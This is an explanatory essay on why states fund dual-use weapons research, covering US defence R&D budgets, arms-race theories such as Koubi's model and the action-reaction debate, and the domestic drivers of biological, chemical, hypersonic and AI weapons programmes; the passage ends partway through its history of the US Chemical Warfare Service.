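# Why states fund dangerous dual-use research: biological, chemical, hypersonic and AI weapons

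## What dual-use research is and how states pay for weapons

Dual-use research produces knowledge or equipment that can serve two very different purposes. For example, the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite network that the US military built and still runs, guides bombs as well as ambulances, airliners and anyone with a phone. States pay for a great deal of dual-use research, including work that could give them weapons they say they would rather nobody had, and scholars disagree about why.

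"Dual-use" has two senses. The first contrasts civilian with military uses. The US Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) uses the term this way when it requests $1 billion for a fund to invest in "often times dual-use technologies" such as quantum computing and advanced materials. (The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The second sense, more common in biology, contrasts protection with harm. Scientists who study how a disease spreads may be trying to develop a vaccine, but what they learn could also help someone spread the disease deliberately. The two senses don't always match, since a vaccine that an army develops for its own soldiers is both military and protective.

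### From an idea to a weapon

Turning money into a weapon takes several kinds of work, usually over many years, and the US budget has a code for each kind. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, sets out the official definitions. Suppose the goal is a very fast missile:

1. Basic research (code 6.1) seeks understanding with no product in mind. Physicists might study how air flows around an object at high speed.
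2. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a general military need, such as a material that survives the heat.
3. In advanced technology development (6.3), engineers build components and try them out, often in simulated conditions, to show that the idea is feasible.
4. Advanced component development and prototypes (6.4) takes the work into realistic operating conditions.
5. System development and demonstration (6.5) covers engineering the whole weapon, preparing to manufacture it and firing it in live tests.
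6. Procurement is the purchase of the weapon in quantity. It has its own part of the budget, outside research and development (R&D).
7. Operational system development (6.7) pays for upgrades to weapons already in service or approved for full production.

Two further codes cover the upkeep of laboratories and test ranges (6.6) and software pilot programmes (6.8). Many projects stop at the third step, as the Pentagon's rules allow.

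Most of the dual-use knowledge comes from the early steps. A finding about airflow may end up in a jet engine or a spacecraft, whereas a finished missile has one job. The early steps are also the cheap ones. The Pentagon calls codes 6.1 to 6.3 its "science and technology" budget, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on R&D, they took only 13% of US military R&D money in fiscal 2025. Upgrades took 37%. (The Congressional Research Service is the research staff of the US Congress.)

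### Who decides in the United States

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law allows it, so each year the administration sends Congress a budget request, which Congress can approve, change or reject. For fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, the Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon. That is 44% more than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

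Congress then normally passes two kinds of law. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and approves programmes and amounts but provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the authorisation process notes that the act is still a fairly reliable guide to what Congress thinks of a programme. The money comes from an appropriations act, which different committees write.

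Congress is often late with the second law. It then passes a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, that keeps money flowing at the previous year's levels. Under a stopgap the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or speed up production unless Congress grants an exception, so a programme that already has a budget line is in a much better position than one that does not. According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 began with a stopgap or a shutdown.

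Congress can also fund defence outside the normal process through "reconciliation", which lets the Senate pass a budget law with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100. The armed services committees write the defence part, and the appropriations committees lose their usual say. In July 2025 Congress used reconciliation to give defence $156.2 billion, available until September 2029, on top of its annual budget. In budget documents, this money is "mandatory" and ordinary annual appropriations are "discretionary".

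The 2025 law named broad purposes and some specific weapons, but it did not divide the money among the usual accounts, which left much of that decision to the Pentagon. In June 2025, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) projected that $37.1 billion of reconciliation money would go to R&D in fiscal 2026. By April 2026, the department's spending plan put the figure at $65.5 billion.

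Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller (its chief budget officer), defended the method, saying the department wanted it for one-time increases and for more flexibility over when to commit the funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the Senate's normal appropriations bills, objected in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed, and that firms will not invest in research or new factories on the basis of one-off payments. CSIS is worried about oversight because about 70% of the reconciliation money in the 2027 request would go to accounts managed by the Secretary of Defense's office, with little public detail on what it would buy.

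The Pentagon now looks unlikely to get most of that money through reconciliation. The administration asked for $350 billion this way for 2027. The budget plans that the House passed and the Senate considered over the summer had room for $60 billion, and by 19 November Republicans had given up hope of a late push for the full amount (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

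### How much money goes into military R&D

Before the Second World War, R&D took less than 1% of the major powers' military spending. By the 1980s it took 11 to 13%. In fiscal 2026 it takes about 21% in the United States, or about 14% excluding upgrades to existing weapons, which not everyone would call research.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the comptroller's table of every unclassified R&D line, has these totals:

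| Kind of work ($ billion) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Components and prototypes (6.4) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 103.8 |
| System development (6.5) | 23.9 | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| Management support (6.6) | 12.7 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Upgrades (6.7) | 51.4 | 69.0 | 132.8 |
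| Software pilots (6.8) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Golden Dome fund (missile defence) | under 0.1 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| **Total** | **143.3** | **210.4** | **343.7** |

The 2027 request is 63% higher than the 2026 total. Reconciliation money accounts for $65.5 billion of the 2026 total and $124.9 billion of the 2027 request, but spending would still rise by half without it.

Some press reports said the request would reduce R&D funding. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported a decline in April, before the Pentagon had published its detailed tables. The request does cut early-stage research, which may be where the idea of a decline came from. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) lists cuts of $207 million to basic research and $1.07 billion to applied research, compared with ordinary 2026 appropriations. Science and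 technology as a whole would drop from 13% of military R&D to about 7.5%, mainly because spending on prototypes and upgrades would grow so much.

The total also depends on what one counts. It includes $58.7 billion for classified programmes but leaves out research on nuclear warheads, which Congress funds through the Department of Energy, and about $1.1 billion of R&D under other headings, mostly medical. Including the $132.8 billion for upgrades makes the largest difference. The White House budget office has not counted upgrades as R&D since the 2018 budget, a change it said would bring its figures closer to international standards. Without upgrades, the 2027 request is nearer $211 billion.

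Congress decides how much of the administration's request to fund. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise $1.1 billion more for R&D than the administration asked for. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide less, at $203 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. If Congress enacts that figure and passes no reconciliation law, US military R&D funding will be slightly lower in 2027 than in 2026, even though the administration requested the largest increase in decades.

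Defence also takes an unusually large share of US government R&D spending. The Congressional Research Service put the share at 50% in fiscal 2024. Sargent put it at 41% for 2022, excluding upgrades, and noted that it was nearly half under the older way of counting. In Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, the share has been well under a fifth in recent years. China publishes no comparable breakdown, so any figure for it is an outside estimate. The United States is the best-documented case but an atypical one, and what holds for the Pentagon may not hold for a state that spends a twentieth of its research budget on defence.

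### Four technologies

Biological weapons use organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. Much of the science behind them is ordinary medicine and microbiology. An offensive programme is work meant to produce a usable weapon. Biodefence is research on detecting, preventing and treating deliberately caused disease, and it can require some of the same laboratories and skills.

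Chemical weapons harm people through the toxic effects of chemicals, some of which also have industrial uses. Chlorine, which German forces released at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2023, but the Pentagon's R&D tables still include a line for their destruction, which falls from $755 million in 2025 to a requested $56 million in 2027.

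Three treaties deal with these two kinds of weapon:

- The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their development or possession.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with the means of delivering them for hostile purposes.
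- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have.

Only the last of these has an inspectorate. Under the BWC, whether a state may hold a given agent depends on its intended use. A state may keep a small quantity of an organism to test a vaccine, for example, but not for a weapons programme.

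Hypersonic missiles fly at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or more and can manoeuvre in flight. One type, the hypersonic glide vehicle, separates from a rocket and steers through the atmosphere without an engine. Another, the hypersonic cruise missile, has an engine that keeps it at that speed. Older ballistic missiles are just as fast, so the new feature is the manoeuvring. Hypersonic technology has fewer civilian uses than the other three technologies, though research on heat-resistant materials and high-speed flight also helps spacecraft. No treaty bans these missiles. The Pentagon has requested $37.9 billion for 2027 to build them and defend against them.

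Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as recognising objects in images, writing code or planning. It is the most general of the four technologies. A model that sorts medical scans can use most of the same methods, and the same chips, as one that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Private firms pay for much of the work, but the Pentagon's reconciliation request also includes $102.5 billion for a category that covers AI, drones and other autonomous systems.

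### The security dilemma

States often say they are arming only to protect themselves, and they may well mean it. But other states can see only laboratories, budgets and missiles, not intentions, so they have to plan for the possibility that the stated purpose is false or will change under the next government. One state's steps to protect itself therefore make others less safe, and they arm in turn. The first state then takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. This cycle, called the security dilemma, can arise even when no state intends to attack another.

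The stated purpose of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, for example, is to stop missiles fired at the United States. But a rival that relies on its missiles to deter an American attack might conclude that the shield would leave it exposed, and build more missiles or ones that can manoeuvre around the defences. Dual-use research can make this worse because outsiders have even less evidence of its purpose. A laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens may look much the same from outside whether its staff are making vaccines or weapons.

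Researchers disagree about how much of the spending the dilemma explains. On the rivalry view, states fund weapons research mainly because rivals have the weapon or may get it. On the domestic view, the demand comes largely from the armed services, firms, laboratories and scientists inside the state who build the weapons. On the restraint view, states can decline a weapon, alone or by treaty, and have done so.

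## The view that rivals force states to spend

On the rivalry view, a state that declines to develop a weapon only makes it more likely that someone else will get it first, because the weapon will be developed anyway. American officials made this argument most plainly in the autumn of 1949, when they were deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb.

### The danger of abstaining alone

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within weeks his advisers were arguing over whether to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, opposed it on moral grounds and expected it to start an arms race. The country's senior officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), disagreed. In a secret memorandum to the defence secretary that November,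 they wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that others could still build it if the United States abstained.

Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave the reasoning in more detail. Strauss sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the US bomb programme, and he was at odds with some of his fellow commissioners. His case went roughly like this:

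- The weapon was probably feasible, with better than even odds.
- Soviet scientists were competent to build it and had certainly known the principle for some time.
- Development might take about two years, so a Soviet project that began a few years earlier could be well along.
- If the United States renounced the weapon alone, the Soviet Union could easily end up as the only country that had it.

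Strauss also thought a public promise to abstain would do harm, because the Kremlin would not believe it and a US reversal during a crisis would look like a sign of hostile intent.

Strauss cited no evidence that a Soviet hydrogen bomb project existed, but his argument did not depend on such evidence. A state wastes money if it builds a weapon that its rival is not building, but if it abstains while the rival builds, it may face the weapon with no way to counter it. Officials who do not know what the rival is building will usually prefer to risk wasting money. However, this reasoning can justify almost any weapon, because nobody can prove that a secret programme does not exist. Advocates of faster military AI now make much the same argument about China.

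Strauss guessed correctly that the Soviet Union was pursuing a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who later wrote a history of the project, reports that a Soviet physicist suggested in a September 1945 memo that an atomic bomb could be used to set off fusion. In June 1948, well before Truman's decision, Igor Tamm formed a group in Moscow to design a hydrogen bomb, according to sakharov.space, a site about the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Strauss was less accurate about timing, since the United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952 and the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb to use fusion until August 1953.

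It is harder to know whether American restraint would have changed Soviet plans. Sakharov, who joined Tamm's group and later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, wrote in a passage reproduced in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* that Soviet leaders would have seen an American refusal as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. He knew the programme from the inside, but he was still guessing what Stalin's government would have done. Goncharov also reports that espionage helped the early Soviet work, so Moscow already knew that Americans were interested in the idea, and each side had some reason to think the other had started.

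### A model of a technology race

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models this kind of reasoning mathematically. Koubi focused on research because the superpowers competed hardest there. By one estimate, the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending in the early 1980s but about 80% of its military R&D. Between 1981 and 1987 the US defence budget grew by 38% in real terms, while military R&D doubled.

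In the model, two states try to develop the same weapon:

1. Development has three stages, which each state must go through in order.
2. In each period, each state chooses its effort, *p*, which is its probability of advancing a stage in that period. Effort costs *c*(*p*), and the cost rises steeply.
3. A state that is behind suffers a loss in every period until it catches up. The winner of the race receives a gain.
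4. Each state looks ahead and picks the effort that gives it the best total, counting what it pays now and what it expects later.

The value function describes that total. In slightly simplified notation, for a state at stage *i* whose rival is at stage *j* and chooses effort *q*:

*V*(*i*, *j*) = the maximum over *p* of: *r*(*i*, *j*) − *c*(*p*) + β[*pq* *V*(*i*+1, *j*+1) + *p*(1−*q*) *V*(*i*+1, *j*) + (1−*p*)*q* *V*(*i*, *j*+1) + (1−*p*)(1−*q*) *V*(*i*, *j*)]

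Here *r* is what the state's present position is worth to it, including any loss from being behind or gain from winning, and β is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. The four terms in the square brackets cover the four possible outcomes: both states advance, only this one does, only the rival does, or neither does. Each state's best effort depends on the other's, so Koubi looked for pairs of efforts where neither state would want to change its own.

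In the benchmark case the cost function is *c*(*p*) = 4*p*³, so doubling the effort multiplies the cost by eight. The last column of the table below comes from the slope of this function, 12*p*². A state raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit, so the slope at the chosen effort measures how much the state values advancing.

| Position | Effort (*p*) | Cost per period | Value of advancing |
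|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Ahead | 0.48 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Behind | 0.62 | 0.95 | 4.6 |

The laggard spends roughly twice as much as the leader, though its chance of advancing is only about 30% higher. Each further increase in that chance costs more than the last, but the laggard accepts the expense because it loses something in every period it is behind. At these spending levels, there is a 32% chance in any period that only the laggard advances and an 18% chance that only the leader does, so the gap is more likely to close than to grow.

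The leader also spends more than it did at the start, because it now has a lead to protect. Together the two states spend about 1.4 per period once one of them is ahead, compared with about 0.3 at the start. A single breakthrough can therefore make a race that began with modest research budgets more than four times as expensive, even though neither state's basic aims have changed.

These figures are numerical solutions for particular inputs. Koubi did not derive a formula that holds for every cost function, and no one can measure a state's *p* or the true cost of raising it. The order of the three efforts is more informative than the exact ratios.

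### Why a military race differs from a patent race

Economists had already modelled firms racing for a patent. In these models, a firm that falls well behind tends to slow down or drop out to save money, because it has little chance of winning and only the first to finish gets anything. The leader can then ease off.

A state that loses a weapons race can't leave the competition. It still faces a rival that has the weapon, which makes it less secure and weakens its position in negotiations until it gets the weapon too. Coming second is therefore still worth a lot. A Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953 was valuable to Moscow even though the Americans had developed one first.

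If military races worked like patent races, a state could end one by taking a big enough lead, because its rival would give up. In Koubi's benchmark, a lead instead prompts the state that is behind to make the greatest effort in the whole race.

### A weapon that nobody needs to start

Koubi's most important result for dual-use research is that rival states may both choose not to develop a weapon, even without a treaty, if it is useful only while the other side lacks it. Each state knows that if it starts, the other will follow, so it can gain only a temporary lead. If development costs more than that lead is worth, neither state starts.

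But if one state starts developing a weapon by mistake, its rival has to follow. In an invented example, development costs 5, the first state to get the weapon gains 3 before its rival catches up, and a state loses 2 for each year that only its rival has the weapon. Starting first means a net loss of 2, so a sensible state would not start. Once its rival has the weapon, however, a state that stays out loses 2 a year indefinitely, which exceeds the cost of development after three years. Both states end up spending 5 on a weapon that gives neither an advantage.

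The first state to start work may have miscalculated the weapon's value, or wrongly believed that its rival had already begun, as when the Allies overestimated German work on biological weapons in the Second World War. As in any security dilemma, the mistake is often hard to see because the rival's response looks like proof that the first state was right. An outsider who sees two states racing therefore can't conclude that the weapon is worth having, or that either state wanted the race.

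Strauss thought the United States should have any weapon an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. Koubi's claim is more qualified. In Koubi's model, abstaining can be the best choice for both sides, but only if each is confident that the other is abstaining too.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

Koubi tested the model on the US-Soviet race to build rockets that could carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Americans concluded that they had fallen behind. If the model is right, the United States should then have raised its effort sharply, and it did. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the government immediately began or accelerated. The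 government also funded new science and engineering studies and new financial aid for college students.

The United States had, however, overestimated the Soviet missile force. In early 1960 the official intelligence estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. After spy planes and the first reconnaissance satellites provided better evidence, a National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Soviet leaders had apparently decided to field only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better design. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap was in America's favour.

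Soviet secrecy contributed to the error by leaving analysts with little evidence, and so did Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who encouraged the impression that he had more missiles than he did. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It attributes the crisis to the impression that the Soviet successes of 1957 made on everyone, including the estimators. Even in 1961 the Air Force's intelligence chief refused to accept the new figure. He put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expected about 250 by mid-1963. US intelligence later estimated that 105 to 120 were operational in October 1963.

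In December 1962, more than a year after the correction, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara still advised President Kennedy to take the stated requirement for strategic weapons, "double it and buy it", because he did not think the country could risk having too few. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, quotes the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech McNamara gave in San Francisco in 1967, described the resulting force of 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 missile launchers on submarines. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, of which 400 would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

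The missile gap only partly supports Koubi's model. American leaders spent heavily to catch up, as the laggard does in the model, but the United States was already ahead. This contradicts the model's assumption that each state knows where it and its rival stand. A real race can be more expensive than the one in the model because both sides may believe they are behind at the same time. Fear of the Soviet Union also may not have been the only cause of the spending, since the armed services and the missile manufacturers had their own reasons to want the money.

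### The dispute over action and reaction

By 1967 McNamara had come to see the competition as an "action-reaction phenomenon". In the San Francisco speech he said that a build-up by one side necessarily triggered a response from the other, whatever either side intended. He argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

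He had privately calculated what would happen if the United States spent $10 billion on missile defences and the Soviet Union did nothing in return. If the United States then struck first, the war would kill about 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans. No Soviet government could accept that, so it would build up its forces until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its own defences and missiles, and the two countries would keep escalating for perhaps two decades.

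McNamara announced a smaller shield in the same speech, ostensibly against China. His department's planners also worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union matched American progress on missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and built a missile defence as well. They thought this unlikely but still sped up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile. A State Department history of the period quotes Spurgeon Keeny, a White House staff member who reviewed the intelligence on Soviet missile defences in December 1965. He found no realistic threat to the United States but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared."

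Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, thought the idea of a spiral was wrong. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the belief that Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then overbuilt to meet it. He collected 51 long-range predictions that US defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1972 about Soviet missile and bomber numbers. In *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) reported that the Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases, and more than the top in 42. On average, the number of missiles grew at least twice as much as predicted. Even during the missile gap, he noted, Americans had underestimated the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they had overestimated the ICBMs.

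Wohlstetter also argued that if "reaction" could mean spending more, less or the same, the theory was a "portentous tautology". A state that expects a large threat may decide that countering it would be too expensive. McNamara himself gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason *not* to build a heavy shield. Conversely, in the 1950s the United States spent huge sums on air defence partly because its planners underestimated how soon missiles would make bombers less important. US spending on strategic forces had also been falling since 1961, when an arms race would be expected to raise it.

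Later critics have added evidence from official histories, some of them once secret. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote a 1981 Pentagon history, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" but no simple cycle. They also quote Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, who told Congress that the Soviets built weapons whether the United States was building or cutting its own. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, cite a classified 1973 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, concluded that "no general theory or model of interaction" covered the range of responses.

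Both groups of critics write in support of US nuclear modernisation and want to rebut the claim that new American weapons would set off a race. This doesn't make their evidence wrong, but it explains why they argue against a theory in which the United States leads, others follow promptly and American restraint would bring restraint in return. They don't deny that the rivals influenced each other. Trachtenberg and colleagues say so explicitly, and even Gray (1982), who was sceptical of the term "arms race", described each superpower in *Understanding the Arms Race* as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes.

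Defenders of the idea make roughly that reply. Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 in the article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that the elder Warnke pointed to a sequence from the 1960s in which the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences, the United States responded with its own defences and with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union then took similar steps. He proposed that the United States suspend some new programmes and see whether Moscow would do the same. Krepon concedes that the two countries were not always in lockstep, but says they always competed, and that differences in their forces and schedules ensured that they took steps to compensate.

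Wohlstetter's numbers are strong evidence against the claim that Americans always overestimated, and they fit Koubi's model well. The model predicts that a laggard will spend more than its rival expects and keep building while the leader levels off. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was the laggard, with far fewer ICBMs than the United States. Brown's remark also fits the model, at least for the period before the Soviet Union caught up. It fits less well afterwards, because Soviet missile numbers rose well past the American level.

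China is a more serious problem for the rivalry view. For about half a century it kept a small nuclear force and did not try to catch up while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. Costlow and colleagues point out that it began a rapid build-up only after the US stockpile had shrunk by more than 80%. They attribute the change to Xi Jinping, China's leader. A defender of the rivalry view could reply that China was too poor to compete earlier, or that it was worried about American missile defences rather than warhead numbers. Neither reply explains the timing very well. The Golden Dome plan makes the worry about missile defences more plausible now, but the build-up was under way before the United States announced that plan.

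Some of the best evidence on the Soviet side comes from a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote against the action-reaction theory. The study found that the number of Soviet weapons was mostly due to the defence industry, which needed steady production, but that the Soviets did respond to American "qualitative technological advances". That exception is significant because the purpose of military R&D is to develop new technology. Koubi's model leaves out the defence industry's influence, since it treats each state as a single decision-maker with one set of interests. On this evidence, rivalry explains fairly well why the Soviet Union pursued new kinds of weapon, but much less well how many it built.

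## The view that demand comes from services, firms and scientists at home

The United States also has a defence industry that needs steady work, and armed services and laboratories that want new projects. On the domestic view, a foreign threat often serves to justify what these groups already wanted. Several people who made this argument had managed weapons research themselves.

### Scientists who propose the weapon first

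Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry from 1960 to 1966, said that in his experience it was "the man in the laboratory, not the soldier or sailor or airman" who first suggested a new nuclear warhead. The warhead then needed a new missile, and the missile needed a new system to fit into. Military chiefs, he said, mostly passed the idea on to ministers as a military need. He thought most people wrongly imagined that commanders saw a threat and asked scientists for a weapon to meet it. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, quotes this passage and calls it "fatuous" in the *Conclusion* to a 1984 study.

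Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and later the Pentagon's head of research, made a similar case about multiple-warhead missiles. In *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), he traced them largely to techniques that engineers already had, such as releasing several satellites from one rocket. If York and Zuckerman were right, a rival's restraint would do little to reduce demand, because laboratories would still come up with ideas for new weapons.

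The domestic view may fit some countries better than others. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, Evangelista (1989) used designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences to compare how the United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons. American ideas for new weapons usually started with scientists and military officers, who looked for allies, promoted the idea and waited for an event abroad to make it seem urgent. Political leaders approved it late in the process. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged people from proposing anything radical. Leaders typically ordered a programme after the Americans had started one, and industry then built the weapon in large numbers. Evangelista describes Soviet industry as better suited to mass-producing fairly simple designs. The domestic view could therefore explain most American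 innovation, and the rivalry view most of the Soviet response.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked why nuclear missiles became so accurate. His case separates the two views within one country because the US Air Force and Navy faced the same Soviet Union but for years wanted different things. The Soviet threat can't explain that difference. The Air Force wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet military targets, which required great accuracy. The Navy office that ran the Polaris submarine missile was content to threaten cities, which are much easier to hit, and it resisted pressure to make the missile more accurate. Guidance specialists, above all Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT, kept improving the instruments and finding customers for them.

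### Contracts that follow one another

In "Why We Buy the Weapons We Do" (1973), the political scientist James Kurth argued that the US government treated each large aerospace production line as something to preserve. When one contract wound down, the firm tended to get another for a similar product. At Fort Worth, for example, General Dynamics went from building the B-58 bomber to building the F-111, and Lockheed's Georgia plant went from one large transport aircraft to a larger one. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative". He also thought that firms in financial trouble had a better chance of winning the next contract.

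In rough outline, the wider mechanism starts when a government creates an agency to develop some kind of weapon, often during a war. The agency's officers specify which weapons the forces need and how many. Firms build plants to meet these requirements, towns come to depend on the plants, and the towns' representatives defend the funding. The agency's experts usually know the most about the weapon, so if someone later asks whether the country still needs it, they supply much of the evidence on what the enemy has.

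Many places now have a stake in such contracts. Lockheed Martin is opening or upgrading more than 20 facilities this year, and its programmes draw on more than 13,000 suppliers, according to a July article from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The article argues that firms invest when the government commits to buying for years ahead.

Keeping a factory busy can also be sensible defence policy. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* points out that weapons production depends on specialised designers and engineers, and warns that the country could lose some of them if production lines close. A follow-on contract therefore doesn't prove that a weapon is unnecessary. Kurth's idea explains who gets the work, and when, better than it explains why the United States wanted long-range bombers.

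Domestic groups can drive demand even if no single group always gets what it wants. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, describes US weapons buying as a shifting balance between firms, the services and legislators, whose interests often conflict. According to the article, neither strategic need nor a unified "military-industrial complex" is enough to explain what the US buys.

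### Technology does not fund itself

Zuckerman's argument is easily confused with the stronger claim that weapons technology advances by itself and governments cannot control it. Leitenberg (1984) rejected that claim in *Studies on Military R&D and Weapons Development*. He wrote the study for a United Nations report on military research that was never published, because the Soviet expert wanted to remove more references to the USSR than the American expert would accept.

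Leitenberg argued that weapons research depends on someone funding it. Scientists work in weapons laboratories because governments built the laboratories and hired them. Officials decide which materials and capabilities to look for and allocate money accordingly, so when useful technology keeps turning up, the system is working as its founders intended. He pointed out that President Eisenhower, who warned in 1961 that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy, had boasted in 1957 of modernising US forces by relying more on science.

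The physicist Kosta Tsipis held a position in between. He thought that major weapons often emerged when separate technologies matured and someone combined them. The Polaris submarine, for example, needed both a compact reactor and a guidance system that worked without outside signals. Tsipis concluded that leaders rarely set out to create a particular weapon and mostly choose among the options the research system offers them. Leitenberg replied that leaders had plainly ordered some of the most important weapons, including the atomic and hydrogen bombs. He also thought York's account of multiple warheads was too selective, since three longer studies had found that policymakers took an explicit interest in them.

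Leitenberg is persuasive on the role of political decisions, but his argument does not refute the domestic view, because politicians can allocate the money and still depend on the services, firms and laboratories for advice on where to spend it. He acknowledged that his study did not try to weigh the push from developers against the pull from users, or to assess the follow-on imperative.

### Fritz Haber and the start of gas warfare

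The history of chemical weapons is a good test because a scientist, a small branch of an army, an industry and a legislature all had a chance to influence it.

Fritz Haber ran a research institute for physical chemistry in Berlin and was already famous for a way of making ammonia, used for both fertiliser and explosives, from nitrogen in the air. Late in 1914 he proposed that the German army use chlorine as a weapon. Many commanders disliked the idea, but one agreed to try it at Ypres. Haber supervised the preparations, and after the attack in April 1915 his institute became the centre of German gas research.

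The German army already wanted a new weapon when Haber steered it towards chlorine. Its offensive in the west had failed and shells were short. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted something that could break the stalemate without overburdening German industry, according to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University. His staff had already asked other chemists for help.

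The rivalry view explains the use of gas after Ypres much better than Germany's first use of it. It predicts that Germany turned to gas because its enemies had, or seemed about to. The French used tear gas grenades in August 1914, but in such small quantities that the Germans failed to notice, as the historian Thomas Faith explains in University of Illinois Press' *Q&A with Behind the Gas Mask author Thomas Faith*. It is therefore hard to treat the German programme as a response to the French one, although all the major armies were looking into gas by then. Within six months of Ypres, Britain had used chlorine, and by 1918 both sides were using gas routinely.

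### An army branch that fought to survive

The United States set up its Chemical Warfare Service in June 1918, and the First World War ended that November. Gas had caused almost a third of American casualties. Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, thought it barbarous and opposed its future use. The service specialised in poison gas, which lacked the obvious peacetime uses of the radios and engines that other technical branches worked on.

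*As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) describes how the US Chemical Warfare Service saved itself. General Amos Fries led the campaign, and in 1919 he gathered some former chemical officers. One organised a veterans' association to lobby Congress, another had contacts in the chemical industry, and a third was a publisher. They wrote articles arguing that gas was humane because only 1,221 of the 70,552 American soldiers treated for gas injuries had died. That figure left out men who died before reaching a hospital. British interviews with German prisoners had suggested that in some cases a quarter or more of gas casualties died.

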